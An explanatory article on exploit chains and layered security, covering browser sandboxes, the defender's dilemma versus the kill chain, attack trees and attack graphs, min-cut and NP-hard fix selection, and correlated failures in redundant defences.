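# Exploit chains and layered security: why closing every chain is harder than blocking one weakness

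## What a chain is, and the two opposite claims about it

An exploit chain is a series of weaknesses in a computer system that an attacker uses one after another, each making the next one reachable, until the last gives the attacker what they wanted. Chains matter because people who build secure systems usually put several barriers in a row, so getting past the first gains an intruder little. How much safety this adds is an old dispute in computer security, and two well-known claims about it conflict. One is that the defender must close every way in while the attacker needs only one. The other is that the attacker must complete every step while the defender need stop only one.

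### A web page, a browser and a sandbox

A web browser is a convenient example because it routinely downloads and runs code from strangers. Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, splits the browser into several running programs, or processes. A *renderer* process handles the content of a web page. A more powerful one, called the *browser process*, deals with the rest of the computer on the renderer's behalf. The renderer runs inside a *sandbox*, an enclosure meant to keep the code in it away from the rest of the machine or network. On Windows, the renderer has so few rights that the browser process must acquire almost every resource for it. One of Chromium's design principles for the sandbox is to assume that the code inside it is malicious.

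Suppose an attacker builds a web page to read the files on a visitor's disk. The attacker first needs a *weakness* in the browser's renderer. A weakness, more often called a vulnerability, is a flaw, a misconfiguration or an exposed credential that lets someone do what the system's designers meant to prevent. In browsers it is often a memory-corruption bug, which lets a hostile page overwrite parts of the program's memory and run the attacker's instructions. An *exploit* is a working use of one weakness. This first exploit gives the attacker control of the renderer but not yet access to the files.

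So the attacker needs a second exploit, perhaps against the browser process or the kernel (the core of the operating system). This exploit works only from inside a renderer that the attacker already controls. Together the two form a *chain*, a sequence of exploits or permitted actions in which each step makes the next possible and the last reaches the attacker's goal. The definition includes permitted actions because many steps, such as logging in with a stolen password, involve no software flaw.

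A *layer* is one defence that an attack must pass, such as a sandbox, a login, a filter or a network rule. *Defence in depth* means using several layers so that the failure of one is not enough for an attack to succeed. Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* roughly indicate how much its maintainers value the extra layer. A bug that lets a page run code inside the sandbox rates High. A bug that lets an attacker escape the sandbox also rates High if the attacker must already control the renderer, and Critical, the top grade, if not. A chain of bugs that ends with code running outside the sandbox also rates Critical.

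Layers protect only against attacks that have to pass through them. If a web page can directly reach a memory-corruption bug in the browser process, that one bug is Critical by itself, because the attacker doesn't have to escape the sandbox.

### "The defender must defend all points"

The first claim is usually called the defender's dilemma. It was in textbooks by 2002. *Writing Secure Code*, a Microsoft Press manual for programmers published that December, has a section on the attacker's advantage with four principles, according to O'Reilly's contents list. The first is "The defender must defend all points; the attacker can choose the weakest point." The others are that defenders can guard only against attacks they know of, must be vigilant all the time, and must play by rules that attackers ignore. The manual still saw value in layered defense, as the contents list includes "Use Defense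 in Depth" among the principles two chapters later.

The IEEE's 2003 review of *Writing Secure Code* criticized the second principle as an example of where people end up without a "design basis", the engineering term for a statement of what a design has to withstand. The complaint also applies to the first principle. Defending "all points" is hopeless unless somebody has said which attackers and goals are in question, and saying so makes the task smaller.

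People often reduce the claim to a slogan: attackers need to succeed once, defenders every time. Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*, a practitioner's blog post, rejects it as a misunderstanding of how a typical attack goes, and adds that people who cite it often lack first-hand experience of investigating one. This is a little unfair, since the claim is partly correct, but the objection has a respectable history. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, compared the two positions. The intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise the enterprise, since in most places a foothold soon gives access to everything else. The defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence to begin responding, and there are more signs to notice as the intruder spreads.

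Bejtlich's version is about detection, and he acknowledges that defenders can notice only what they can see. The security team often doesn't own the machines it would have to watch. Detecting one sign also only starts a response, which may not arrive in time, so it isn't equivalent to stopping one step.

### "Just one mitigation"

Two years later three analysts at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin gave the second claim its best-known form. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, borrowed the term "kill chain" from American military doctrine, where it names the steps from finding a target to striking it. Military planners call the process a chain because a failure at any point interrupts the whole of it. The three analysts divided an intrusion into seven phases:

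1. reconnaissance, in which the intruder picks and studies a target;
2. weaponization, which means packing an exploit and a remote-control program into, say, a PDF file;
3. delivery, most often by email, website or USB stick;
4. exploitation, when the intruder's code runs;
5. installation of a backdoor, so that the intruder can return;
6. command and control, the connection from the infected machine back to the intruder;
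7. actions on objectives, such as copying out the data.

The analysts reasoned that an intruder has to get through all seven, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". They concluded that such attackers have "no inherent advantage" over defenders, contrary to what they called conventional wisdom.

The kill chain's links are phases of an operation, and unlike the links in the browser example, most of them involve no software weakness. Both browser exploits, the renderer takeover and the sandbox escape, would fit inside phase four. A seven-phase kill chain therefore doesn't mean seven layers of defence, and a defender may have nothing in place at several of the phases. Attackers also don't all have to go through every phase. Rapid7's *The Dangers Of Linear Thinking* points out that attackers aren't bound to follow the kill chain, and that some keep their access without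 malware. "Every step must succeed" applies only to the steps of the chain the attacker has chosen.

Hutchins and colleagues had in mind well-funded spies who keep trying for years, so they could not assume that a blocked attacker would give up. They argued that attackers reuse tools and infrastructure because these cost money. An intruder with a brand-new exploit may well deliver it through a server from an earlier attack. Defenders who study each attempt, including the later steps that a blocked email never got to carry out, can recognise the reused parts next time. Their example is three malicious emails in March 2009. The third carried a zero-day, a weakness unknown at the time to those who could fix it, but it installed the same backdoor as the first two and came through an internet address that the second had also used. The company's team stopped it.

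The company's own team selected this one case, and the attacker in it changed the exploit but kept a great deal else. Recognising old parts doesn't help against an attacker who replaces everything between attempts. The analysts knew this, and their stated aim was to force attackers into the expense of replacing everything. They wrote that the defender keeps the advantage *if* countermeasures arrive faster than the attacker adapts. They left the size of that expense to later research.

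### All of these, any of these

Both claims are true, because the kill-chain argument is about a single chain while the defender's dilemma is about the whole set. Suppose the browser's renderer has two exploitable flaws and its sandbox has two holes. Either flaw works with either hole, so the attacker has four chains to choose from, and repairing one renderer flaw leaves two of them working. This is the defender's dilemma, and it favours the attacker because any one working chain is enough. The kill-chain argument favours the defender because every step in a chain must succeed. An attacker with many renderer exploits but no way out of the sandbox still cannot read the visitor's files.

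The example also shows that a defender can close every chain without fixing every flaw. Repairing the two holes in the sandbox breaks all four chains, so the defender can fix the renderer flaws later. This assumes that the sandbox has only two holes and that no single bug leads straight to the browser process.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier devised the first widely used notation for this mixture of "all" and "any". His *Attack Trees* (1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root of a diagram and the ways of reaching it on the branches below. In his example, the goal is to open a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed badly in the first place. Any one of these is enough, so the goal is an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop on the owner, which is an AND node because the thief must both listen to the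 conversation and get the owner to say the combination.

An analyst marks each lowest branch as possible or impossible, then works up the tree. An OR node is possible if any branch below it is, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. An OR node costs the attacker as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs as much as all its branches added together. An extra required step therefore always adds to the attacker's cost, whereas making one of several alternatives more expensive may add very little. In Schneier's made-up figures, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person better, so that the bribe would have to be $80,000, the cost of getting in rises only to $60,000, because the thief switches to threats.

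The method's weakness is that it depends on people thinking of every branch. Schneier recommended passing the tree around to colleagues, over several months if necessary, and conceded that there is always a chance that an attack has been forgotten. Forgetting an alternative attack (an OR branch) harms the defender more than forgetting an obstacle (an AND branch), because it makes the system look safer than it is, whereas a missing obstacle makes it look less safe.

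The notation doesn't determine which of the two effects is larger, or when. That depends on how many chains a real system contains, how many steps they share, whether the layers fail independently, and how hard it is for an attacker to try again after failing.

### Lists and graphs

Most organisations keep their security problems in lists rather than trees. John Lambert, a security specialist at Microsoft, made the standard complaint about this in April 2015: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." He added that attackers win as long as this is true. A graph here is a set of points connected by lines, and in an attack graph, the lines are steps an attacker can take.

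In *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*, Lambert (2015) was writing about lists of assets, although people often quote the remark as if it were about lists of software flaws. These assets are the servers, workstations and accounts that a company ranks by importance and protects accordingly. In his example, an intruder controls a shared server and can collect the passwords of the hundreds of employees who log in to it. Two of those employees are administrators of two other workstations. On each of these, the intruder finds the credentials of a further person, and both of these people are administrators of the machine that the company most wants to protect. The intruder then has two separate routes to that machine, and neither needs a bug after the initial break-in. The intermediate workstations would sit near the bottom of a list ranked by importance. Lambert concluded that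 everything the valuable machine depends on needs protection as thorough as the machine itself.

The same reasoning applies to flaws. Ranking browser bugs one at a time can miss the harm they do in combination. Chromium aims to get the fix for a Critical issue to all users in under 30 days, and for a High one in under 60. If different people report the two bugs of the browser chain separately, each is graded High and gets the 60-day target. The Medium grade includes bugs that are harmless alone but could do harm when combined with others, such as information leaks that help an attacker exploit memory corruption. A bug that merely "reduces the effectiveness of the sandbox" is an example of Low, and after 30 days the project no longer insists that a developer take charge of a Low bug.

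These grades were clearly designed with chains in mind. An escape from the sandbox is rated High on the assumption that someone else will supply the first half of the chain, and once there is evidence that attackers are using a bug, the target drops to seven days or less whatever its grade. But a grade attached to one flaw cannot show that its seriousness depends on which other flaws exist this month, or that repairing it would achieve nothing while an equivalent one stays open. The problem is familiar enough that FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the manual for the scoring system that much of the industry uses to rank flaws, has a section on vulnerability chaining.

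Lambert's post is less gloomy than its title. Defenders, he wrote, can have full information about their own network, while an intruder has to explore it piece by piece. They have this advantage only if their information is accurate, however. Lambert warned against managing from dated diagrams and incomplete inventories, and the intruder studies the network as it is. Defenders can also remove lines from the graph without finding a single bug, by having fewer administrators, requiring a second proof of identity at login, or changing passwords after a theft. A year after Lambert's post, Andy Robbins and two colleagues released BloodHound, a free program that draws such graphs of corporate networks. According to Robbins, in *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack*, it finds in seconds routes that used to take days or weeks of manual work, and it changed how networks look to defenders and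 to the consultants hired to break into them.

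## The mathematics of counting chains and cutting them

The number of chains in a system can grow much faster than the number of flaws, but a defender doesn't have to close the chains one at a time, as in the browser example. Suppose a system has three layers, one behind another, with five exploitable flaws in each, and the attacker's goal lies behind the third. Any one flaw gets the attacker through its layer, so the fifteen flaws make 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 chains.

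Fixing one flaw removes the 25 chains that use it and leaves 100. Each further fix in the same layer removes another 25, so five fixes remove all 125. Four fixes are never enough, because there are five chains no two of which share a flaw. One uses the first flaw in every layer, another uses the second flaw in every layer, and so on. A single fix breaks at most one of these five chains.

The five fixes do have to be in the same layer, however. A defender who spreads them evenly gets much less for the same work:

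| Fixes made | Chains left, all fixes in one layer | Chains left, fixes spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 50 | 64 |
| 5 | 0 | 36 |
| 9 | 0 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 |

After twelve spread-out fixes, the defender has closed 124 of the 125 chains, but an attacker who finds the last one still reaches the goal.

The number of chains is also a poor measure of danger. The first layer alone would allow five chains. Adding the other two raises the number to 125, although the attacker now has more to do. Ten such layers would allow 9,765,625 chains, and five fixes would still close them all, because the defender only has to fix the flaws in the layer that has the fewest. Adding a fourth layer with a single flaw to the original three would leave the number of chains at 125 but reduce the fixes needed from five to one.

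### A leaked credential

Now suppose the password leaks for a maintenance account on a machine just in front of the third layer. An attacker can log in there and use any of the third layer's five flaws, which adds five chains, for a total of 130. Clearing the first or second layer closes the original 125 chains but leaves these five open. Clearing the third layer closes all 130, still with five fixes. A defender who clears the first or second layer instead must also change the password, which makes six.

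So the leak has barely changed the number of chains but has changed which layer is worth clearing. A defender who doesn't know about the leak has no reason to prefer the third layer, and clearing either of the other two leaves a way in.

The fastest way to close every chain also depends on how long each fix takes. If a repair in the third layer takes three days and every other fix takes one, clearing the third layer takes fifteen days, while clearing the first layer and changing the password takes six.

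### Building the graph

Real networks aren't arranged in a neat row of layers, so someone first has to work out which attack steps lead to which others. In 2002 people still usually did this by hand. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, describes red teams (specialists who test an organisation by attacking it) drawing attack graphs on floor-to-ceiling whiteboards, and calls the method impractical for graphs with more than about a hundred points.

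Cynthia Phillips and Laura Swiler proposed attack graphs in 1998, and a program based on their work built the graph forwards from the attacker's starting position. In a 2002 paper, reprinted in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004), Oleg Sheyner and four colleagues instead automated the process with a *model checker*, a program engineers use to verify that, for example, a circuit can never enter a forbidden state. If it can, the model checker prints a sequence of events that leads there.

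Sheyner and colleagues gave a model checker a set of facts about a network, such as which services each machine runs and which machines can connect to each other, along with what each attack requires and what it changes. They had it check the claim that an intruder never gets full control of the database machine. Any sequence of attacks that refutes the claim is a chain. An ordinary model checker stops after printing one chain, so they modified theirs to produce a graph of all of them.

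The test network had two machines behind a firewall, a sensor watching traffic from outside, and four kinds of attack. In one chain, the intruder takes over the first machine through a flaw in its remote-access service. The intruder then plants a file on the database machine that makes it trust other machines, logs in without a password, and uses a flaw in a local program to get full control. The sensor doesn't watch traffic between the two machines, so an intruder who completes the first step undetected can complete the rest undetected too.

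The analysis of this graph shows why a list of flaws can mislead. The intruder can do without the flaw that looks most serious, the one in the remote-access service that gives a stranger full control of a machine in one step, although avoiding it sets off the alarm. The other three steps are all necessary, so preventing any one of them protects the database. One of the three is an ordinary remote login, which no scan for software flaws would report.

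This small network took about five seconds to analyse. Sheyner and colleagues then added two machines, four kinds of attack, several new flaws and more firewall settings. The resulting graph had 5,948 points and 68,364 lines, and took two hours to produce on a computer of the time. They blamed most of the delay on their own graph-drawing code, as the model checking took only five minutes. But a person can't read a graph with thousands of points for a handful of machines.

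### The assumption that nothing is lost

The graphs grow so fast because each point represents the state of the whole network. *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023), a survey of 70 kinds of attack graph, calls this type a state-enumeration graph. If an intruder can take over twenty machines in any order, there are 2²⁰, or just over a million, possible combinations of compromised and uncompromised machines.

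Paul Ammann, Duminda Wijesekera and Saket Kaushik avoided this in 2002 by assuming *monotonicity*, which means that an attacker never loses a privilege once gained and no exploit removes the conditions another needs. The order in which the intruder takes the twenty machines then makes no difference, so the graph needs twenty points, one for each machine, with lines showing which gains make which others possible. Wachter calls this type a dependency graph.

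The assumption that an intruder never loses an advantage is often false. In Jha and colleagues' model, breaking into a machine through its remote-access service also stops the service, so the intruder can't get in that way again. An exploit may also crash the machine it targets, a company may change a stolen password, or a response team may remove the intruder partway through the attack. A monotone graph leaves out these losses.

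Although inaccurate, this assumption is mostly safe for a defender looking for a cut. If no exploit depends on something being absent, every chain that works in reality also works in the simplified graph, which may contain some impossible chains as well. A set of fixes that breaks every chain in the graph therefore breaks all the real ones, provided the graph's other facts are right, though the defender may do some unnecessary work. The assumption does more harm when someone is judging the value of detection, because detection helps by taking away what the intruder has gained. A monotone graph cannot represent Bejtlich's defender, who needs to notice only one sign of an intruder to respond.

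### The easy version of the problem

With a graph in hand, the defender wants the cheapest set of fixes that cuts every path from the start to the goal. Trying every combination of fixes or listing every chain is impractical for a large graph, but neither is necessary if each fix removes exactly one line.

The max-flow min-cut theorem, which Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson published in 1956, gives a way to find the cheapest cut. If each line is a pipe whose capacity is the price of removing it, the largest possible flow from start to goal equals the price of the cheapest cut. A computer can find this flow by sending some along one route, then along another, and rerouting earlier flow where that helps. When no more fits, the cheapest cut can be found among the full pipes.

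In the three-layer example with equal repair times, five chains that share no flaws each carry one unit of flow. No more flow fits, so the smallest cut removes five flaws. The calculation uses the fifteen lines without listing the 125 chains. For ten layers, it would use fifty lines instead of nearly ten million chains. The same method also works when repair times differ, and finds the six-day answer in the version with the leaked password and the slow repairs.

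The method also requires that each step depend only on the position the attacker has already reached. Exploits that need two things at once, such as a password and a stolen phone, don't meet this requirement. Suppose an attacker can reach the goal with any of several pairs of credentials, and the defender wants to revoke as few credentials as possible while removing at least one from every pair. This is the vertex cover problem, and nobody knows a fast method that solves it in every case.

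### One flaw, many links

The easy version also assumes that each line has its own fix. In practice, a flaw in a common program may appear on every machine that runs it, and one update may remove all of those lines. Suppose the first two layers of the example run the same software and share one of their flaws. Repairing that flaw leaves 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 chains, so it removes 45 instead of 25. Fixes that remove several lines at once make it much harder to choose the best set.

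Sheyner and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of attacks to prevent is *NP-complete*. No known method is always fast for any problem in this large family, and a fast method for one would give fast methods for all. Jha and colleagues then related the problem more closely to another member of the family, *hitting set*, where the task is to pick as few items as possible so that each of several groups contains at least one of them. For exploit chains, each group is the set of flaws that one chain uses.

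To prove that the defender's problem is this hard, Jha and colleagues showed how to turn any hitting-set problem into an attack graph. They draw a separate route from start to goal for each group. Every route has one step for each item, in the same order, and a step requires the corresponding attack only if the item belongs to that route's group. An intruder who follows a route needs exactly the attacks in its group, so the smallest set of fixes that blocks every route is the smallest hitting set. The graph is not much larger than the original problem, so a fast way to find the smallest set of fixes would also solve hitting set quickly.

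The worked example has three attacks, A, B and C, and three groups: {A, B}, {B, C} and {B}. The three routes share no lines, so blocking them line by line means removing three lines. But all three routes use attack B, so a single fix for B blocks them all. The max-flow calculation doesn't reflect this because it counts B three times.

Only finding the *smallest* set of fixes is hard. A proposed set can be checked easily by deleting the lines it removes and seeing whether the goal is still reachable. Finding some set that works is also easy, since you can keep adding fixes until the goal is out of reach. In the three-layer example, though, adding them in an unlucky order would lead to thirteen fixes instead of five.

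A better quick method is the *greedy* one, which always repairs the flaw that appears in the most unbroken chains, but it can make more repairs than necessary. Suppose there are six chains, with flaw P in three of them and flaw Q in the other three, so that repairing P and Q breaks all six. A third flaw, R, is in two of P's chains and two of Q's. The greedy method repairs R first because that breaks four chains. It then needs two more repairs for the other two chains, making three in all.

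Sheyner and Wing explain in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* that hitting set can be converted into set cover, for which textbooks already had approximate methods. From this, Jha and colleagues derived a guarantee that the greedy method never uses more than H(d) times the smallest possible number of fixes, where d is the number of different attack sets that contain the most common flaw and H(d) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d. The sum grows slowly, to about 3.8 for d = 25 and 14.4 for d = 1,000,000. The greedy method is fast only if there is a quick way to count the attack sets that contain each flaw without listing them.

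This guarantee is weak for small systems. In the three-layer example, it limits the number of fixes to nineteen, but there are only fifteen flaws. The greedy method needs only five fixes there. After the first repair, fixing another flaw in the same layer would break 25 more chains, while fixing one in a different layer would break only 20, so the method stays in the same layer until it finishes. NP-completeness is also a worst-case result, and doesn't show that typical company networks are among the worst cases.

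Shared parts cause similar problems in other diagrams. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, surveyed more than 30 methods related to Schneier's attack trees. In a pure tree, most calculations take time proportional to the number of nodes. If branches can share a node, the time may in theory grow exponentially, though the survey describes it as still acceptable in practice.

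### Permissions in a company directory

Most large companies manage accounts and access with Microsoft's Active Directory. The points in its attack graph are accounts, computers and groups. Most of the lines are permissions or logged-in sessions, and a defender can usually consider removing each one separately. Ngo's doctoral thesis, *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), therefore compares separating an ordinary account from the administrators' accounts to finding a minimum cut, which is easy to compute. But the thesis proves that every defence problem it studies is computationally hard, because of conditions that the easy version ignores.

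One such condition is a limit on how many changes the company can make. If even the smallest complete cut exceeds that limit, the defender has to settle for the best partial result. Ngo lists earlier research on two versions of this problem. One is to make the shortest remaining route as long as possible, and the other is to leave as few ordinary accounts as possible with any route. Both are hard, even though finding a complete cut is easy.

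Many companies deal with this by ranking the lines and starting at the top. Two free programs that Ngo describes, GoodHound and PlumHound, rank each line by how many of the shortest routes go through it. In the three-layer example every flaw is on 25 chains, so all fifteen tie. A defender who picks five at random may well spread them over the layers, and an even spread leaves 36 chains. Recalculating the ranking after every fix, which amounts to the greedy method, would solve the problem here.

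Some permissions can't be removed because people need them for their work. In the three-layer example, just one unfixable flaw in each layer leaves a chain that no set of fixes can close. For such cases, Ngo studies where to put decoys, which are machines or accounts that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. One model is designed to maximise the time between the first alarm and the takeover of an administrator's account. It also accounts for changes in the graph as people log in and out and leave credentials behind. Because of these changes, a cut calculated in the morning may no longer block every chain by the afternoon.

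Finally, somebody has to approve each change, and reviewing every permission in advance would take administrators far too long, because real graphs of this kind often have hundreds of thousands of points and millions of lines. Ngo proposes a program that shows the administrator one complete attack route at a time, and the administrator chooses which of its lines to remove. The program repeats this until no route is left or it reaches a limit on the number of routes shown. Choosing routes to minimize the expected number shown is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP-complete problem. Ngo therefore relies mostly on approximate methods for large graphs.

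A second version applies the administrator's answer about one permission to all others with similar features. This should save a lot of work, but an administrator who mistakenly keeps one dangerous permission also keeps all the ones that resemble it.

### Attackers who switch routes

A cut closes every known chain, so it doesn't matter which one the attacker would have chosen. If a complete cut is too expensive, some chains stay open, and the attacker's choice matters a great deal because an attacker blocked on one chain can try another.

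Jha and colleagues worked through a small example of this on their two-machine network, using made-up probabilities. An intruder who chose the best route had a 20% chance of reaching the database unnoticed. This route went through the first machine, where the only risk of detection was the initial break-in. Adding a sensor between the two machines cut the chance on that route to 0.5%. But the intruder could then do better by attacking the database machine directly from outside, so the overall chance fell only to 2.5%. An analyst who looked only at the original route would have underestimated the remaining chance by a factor of five.

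That calculation needed a graph of all the network's states. Tan, Chin and Ling (2026) found a much faster method for one class of graphs in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*. *Series-parallel* graphs can be built by placing parts one after another or side by side as alternatives. The three-layer example is series-parallel, and remains so after the password leaks. Each line in the graph stands for a control, such as a login or a firewall. An attempt on a control takes some time and succeeds with a known probability, which never rises after a failure. After a set number of failures, the control locks the attacker out for good. The attacker sees the result of every attempt and can switch to any other control within reach. Success is worth more the sooner the attacker reaches the goal.

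The number of possible plans is enormous, because each has to cover every combination of successes and failures. Tan and colleagues proved that the attacker can play perfectly with a simple rule, by scoring each available control and always attempting the one with the highest score. A control's score is how valuable an alternative would have to be for the attacker to do better by switching to it. The score depends on the control's own history and what lies behind it, not on the state of the alternatives beside it. In their tests, calculating all the scores took under 15 seconds for every graph, while a standard solver failed to finish any of them within 15 minutes.

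One of their examples shows how listing chains separately can mislead an attacker. The attacker can take a slow route that is certain to succeed and takes 2.5 units of time, or a first step that is certain to succeed, takes one unit and opens up twenty further steps. Each further step takes a tenth of a unit and can be tried once, with a 10% chance of success. The attacker has to take the first step only once and can then try all twenty. But if the second option is listed as twenty separate chains, it looks bad, because each chain seems to need its own first step and then probably fails. An attacker who plans from the list therefore chooses the slow route and gets a value of 0.082. The best plan gets 0.177, more than twice as much.

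The defender in this model can't remove flaws but can divide a fixed amount of delay among the controls. The amount is limited because slower controls also annoy legitimate users. Tan and colleagues show how to calculate the best division against the best attacker. This took longer than calculating the scores, at 20 minutes on average for a graph of 12 controls with many allowed attempts and two to six hours for artificial graphs with hundreds of controls.

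The restriction to series-parallel graphs is serious. If a second leaked password in the three-layer example led from just behind the first layer straight to the goal, the graph would no longer be series-parallel and the result wouldn't apply. Each control may also appear only once, so the model leaves out flaws that several layers share. Finding the best attack becomes weakly NP-hard if some goals require the attacker to complete several parallel branches instead of any one of them. The model also needs success probabilities, which few defenders know.

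### Lines that nobody has drawn

A computer can find the cheapest cut through millions of chains without listing them, as long as every line is known and has its own affordable fix. The number of chains is therefore not the main obstacle in any of these problems. They become difficult when flaws are shared, when fixes are expensive or impossible, and when lines are missing from the graph. Missing lines are probably the worst of these, because better algorithms don't help with them. An approximate method may waste some fixes, but it still closes every chain in the graph. If the graph is incomplete, even an exact method can leave the goal open while its result shows the goal as safe.

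Jha and colleagues prove that their graphs are exhaustive, but the proof covers only the attacks that somebody has described to the program. Sheyner and colleagues hoped that a library of such descriptions would grow faster than the attackers' arsenal. Collecting the facts about a network is also hard. According to Wachter, the unsolved problems that Lippmann and Ingols named in *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (2005) included getting the information needed to build the graph and working out which machines can reach which others. Wachter judged in 2023 that these problems were still partly unresolved. Programs such as BloodHound have made it much easier to collect permissions from a company directory, but a directory does not record a password that an employee has pasted into a document.

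Suppose the first layer in the three-layer example has a sixth flaw that no defender knows about. Fixing the five known flaws there still leaves 25 chains open, because the sixth flaw can be combined with any of the 25 pairs of flaws in the other two layers. If the defender has also fixed every known flaw in the second layer, the attacker needs another unknown flaw to get past it. The first five fixes are enough to break every known chain, and the next five protect against a single unknown flaw. Researchers have turned this idea into a measure called *k-zero-day safety*, which counts how many unknown flaws an attacker would need. The extra fixes help much less if both layers run the same software, because one unknown flaw may then open both.

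## When the protection of several layers multiplies, and when it does not

A fix either closes a chain or leaves it open, but most layers, such as spam filters and intrusion alarms, stop some attacks and miss others. Suppose an attack has to pass three such layers, and each lets through 1 attack in 100. If the layers fail independently, an attack that has passed one is no more likely than any other to pass the next, so the rates multiply and 1 attack in 1,000,000 passes all three (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). But if a tenth of the attacks that pass the first layer also pass the other two, 1 in 1,000 passes all three (1/100 × 1/10). That is a thousand times as many, even though testing each layer by itself could give 1 in 100 in both cases.

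Independence is rare partly because layers share parts. All three may run the same operating system or accept the same administrator's password. A flaw in a package service exposes every sandbox that fetches software through it. A *common failure* occurs when one cause defeats several layers at once. Removing shared parts makes common failures less likely, but it isn't enough to make the layers independent.

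### Inputs that are hard for everyone

The explanation comes from research on software for aircraft and other critical systems. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions together and acts on the majority's answer. Engineers hoped this would make the software more reliable. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and do so independently, they fail together once in a million runs.

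At NASA, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why versions may fail together more often than this even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on input x. Two versions chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

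P(both fail) = mean of θ² ≥ (mean of θ)²

The right-hand side is the value we would expect under independence. The two sides differ by the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from input to input and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

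The gap is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated. Suppose 98% of attacks can't pass any of the three layers, while the other 2% have a 1 in 2 chance of passing each one. Each layer still lets through 1 attack in 100. But 1 in 400 attacks passes all three (2% × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2), even though the layers share no parts and fail independently on any particular attack.

In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, nearly 99% of inputs cause no failures, and the hardest cause a tenth of all program versions to fail. A single version fails twice in 10,000 runs on average. Five versions would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but in their model it takes seventeen. These numbers apply to majority voting, where extra versions can make failure more likely on inputs that most programmers get wrong. Security layers don't have that problem,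 because one working layer is enough to stop an attack.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Eckhardt and Lee had little evidence about how much difficulty varies in practice. Knight and Leveson provided some in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

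Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each version, because a common set might have filtered out the mistakes that several versions shared. They then ran all 27 versions on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the versions never failed, and only four failed on more than 1 case in 1,000. But on 1,255 cases, more than one version failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases, which is about 100 standard deviations fewer. On two cases, eight versions failed.

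Some pairs of versions often failed on the same cases. One version from Virginia failed 323 times, and one version from Irvine failed on every one of those cases too. The Irvine version failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases overall, so if the two had failed independently, they would be expected to fail together less than once.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused either mistake. About half of the faults they found involved two or more versions. One possible explanation they gave was that compilers and tests tend to catch unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

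The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had less than a year's experience of programming outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for every program, or that multiple versions were useless. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had misdescribed it. According to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, the method has recently become attractive again because language models make extra versions cheap. Versions by the same model may well share more mistakes than versions by different students.

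Proving that failures are independent is much harder than finding that they aren't. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. To be 95% confident that at most 1 attack in 1,000,000 passes all three layers, a tester would need about three million attacks without a success. About 3,000 would be enough to rule out a rate as high as 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence. Testing the layers together can therefore expose serious overlap with a practical number of attacks, provided the test attacks resemble real ones.

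### From mistakes to attacks

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argued in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that this mathematics applies to security even though attackers act deliberately. A defender doesn't know which attack will come next or whether it will succeed, and probability describes that uncertainty even when the attacker is certain what to do.

Their main example is a pair of intrusion detectors, A and B. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that A misses attack x, and Q_A the average of this over all attacks, and similarly for B. If they fail independently on each particular attack, then

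P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks. Eckhardt and Lee picked both versions from the same population, so their extra term was a variance and could never be negative. Two detectors that work in different ways can have a negative covariance, in which case the pair misses fewer attacks than it would if the detectors failed independently.

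Choosing the two best detectors can therefore be a mistake. Suppose half of all attacks use malicious attachments and half use stolen passwords, and the detectors miss the following proportions:

| Detectors | Attachments missed | Stolen passwords missed | All attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| A and B together | 1% | 25% | 13% |
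| A and C together | 6% | 10% | 8% |

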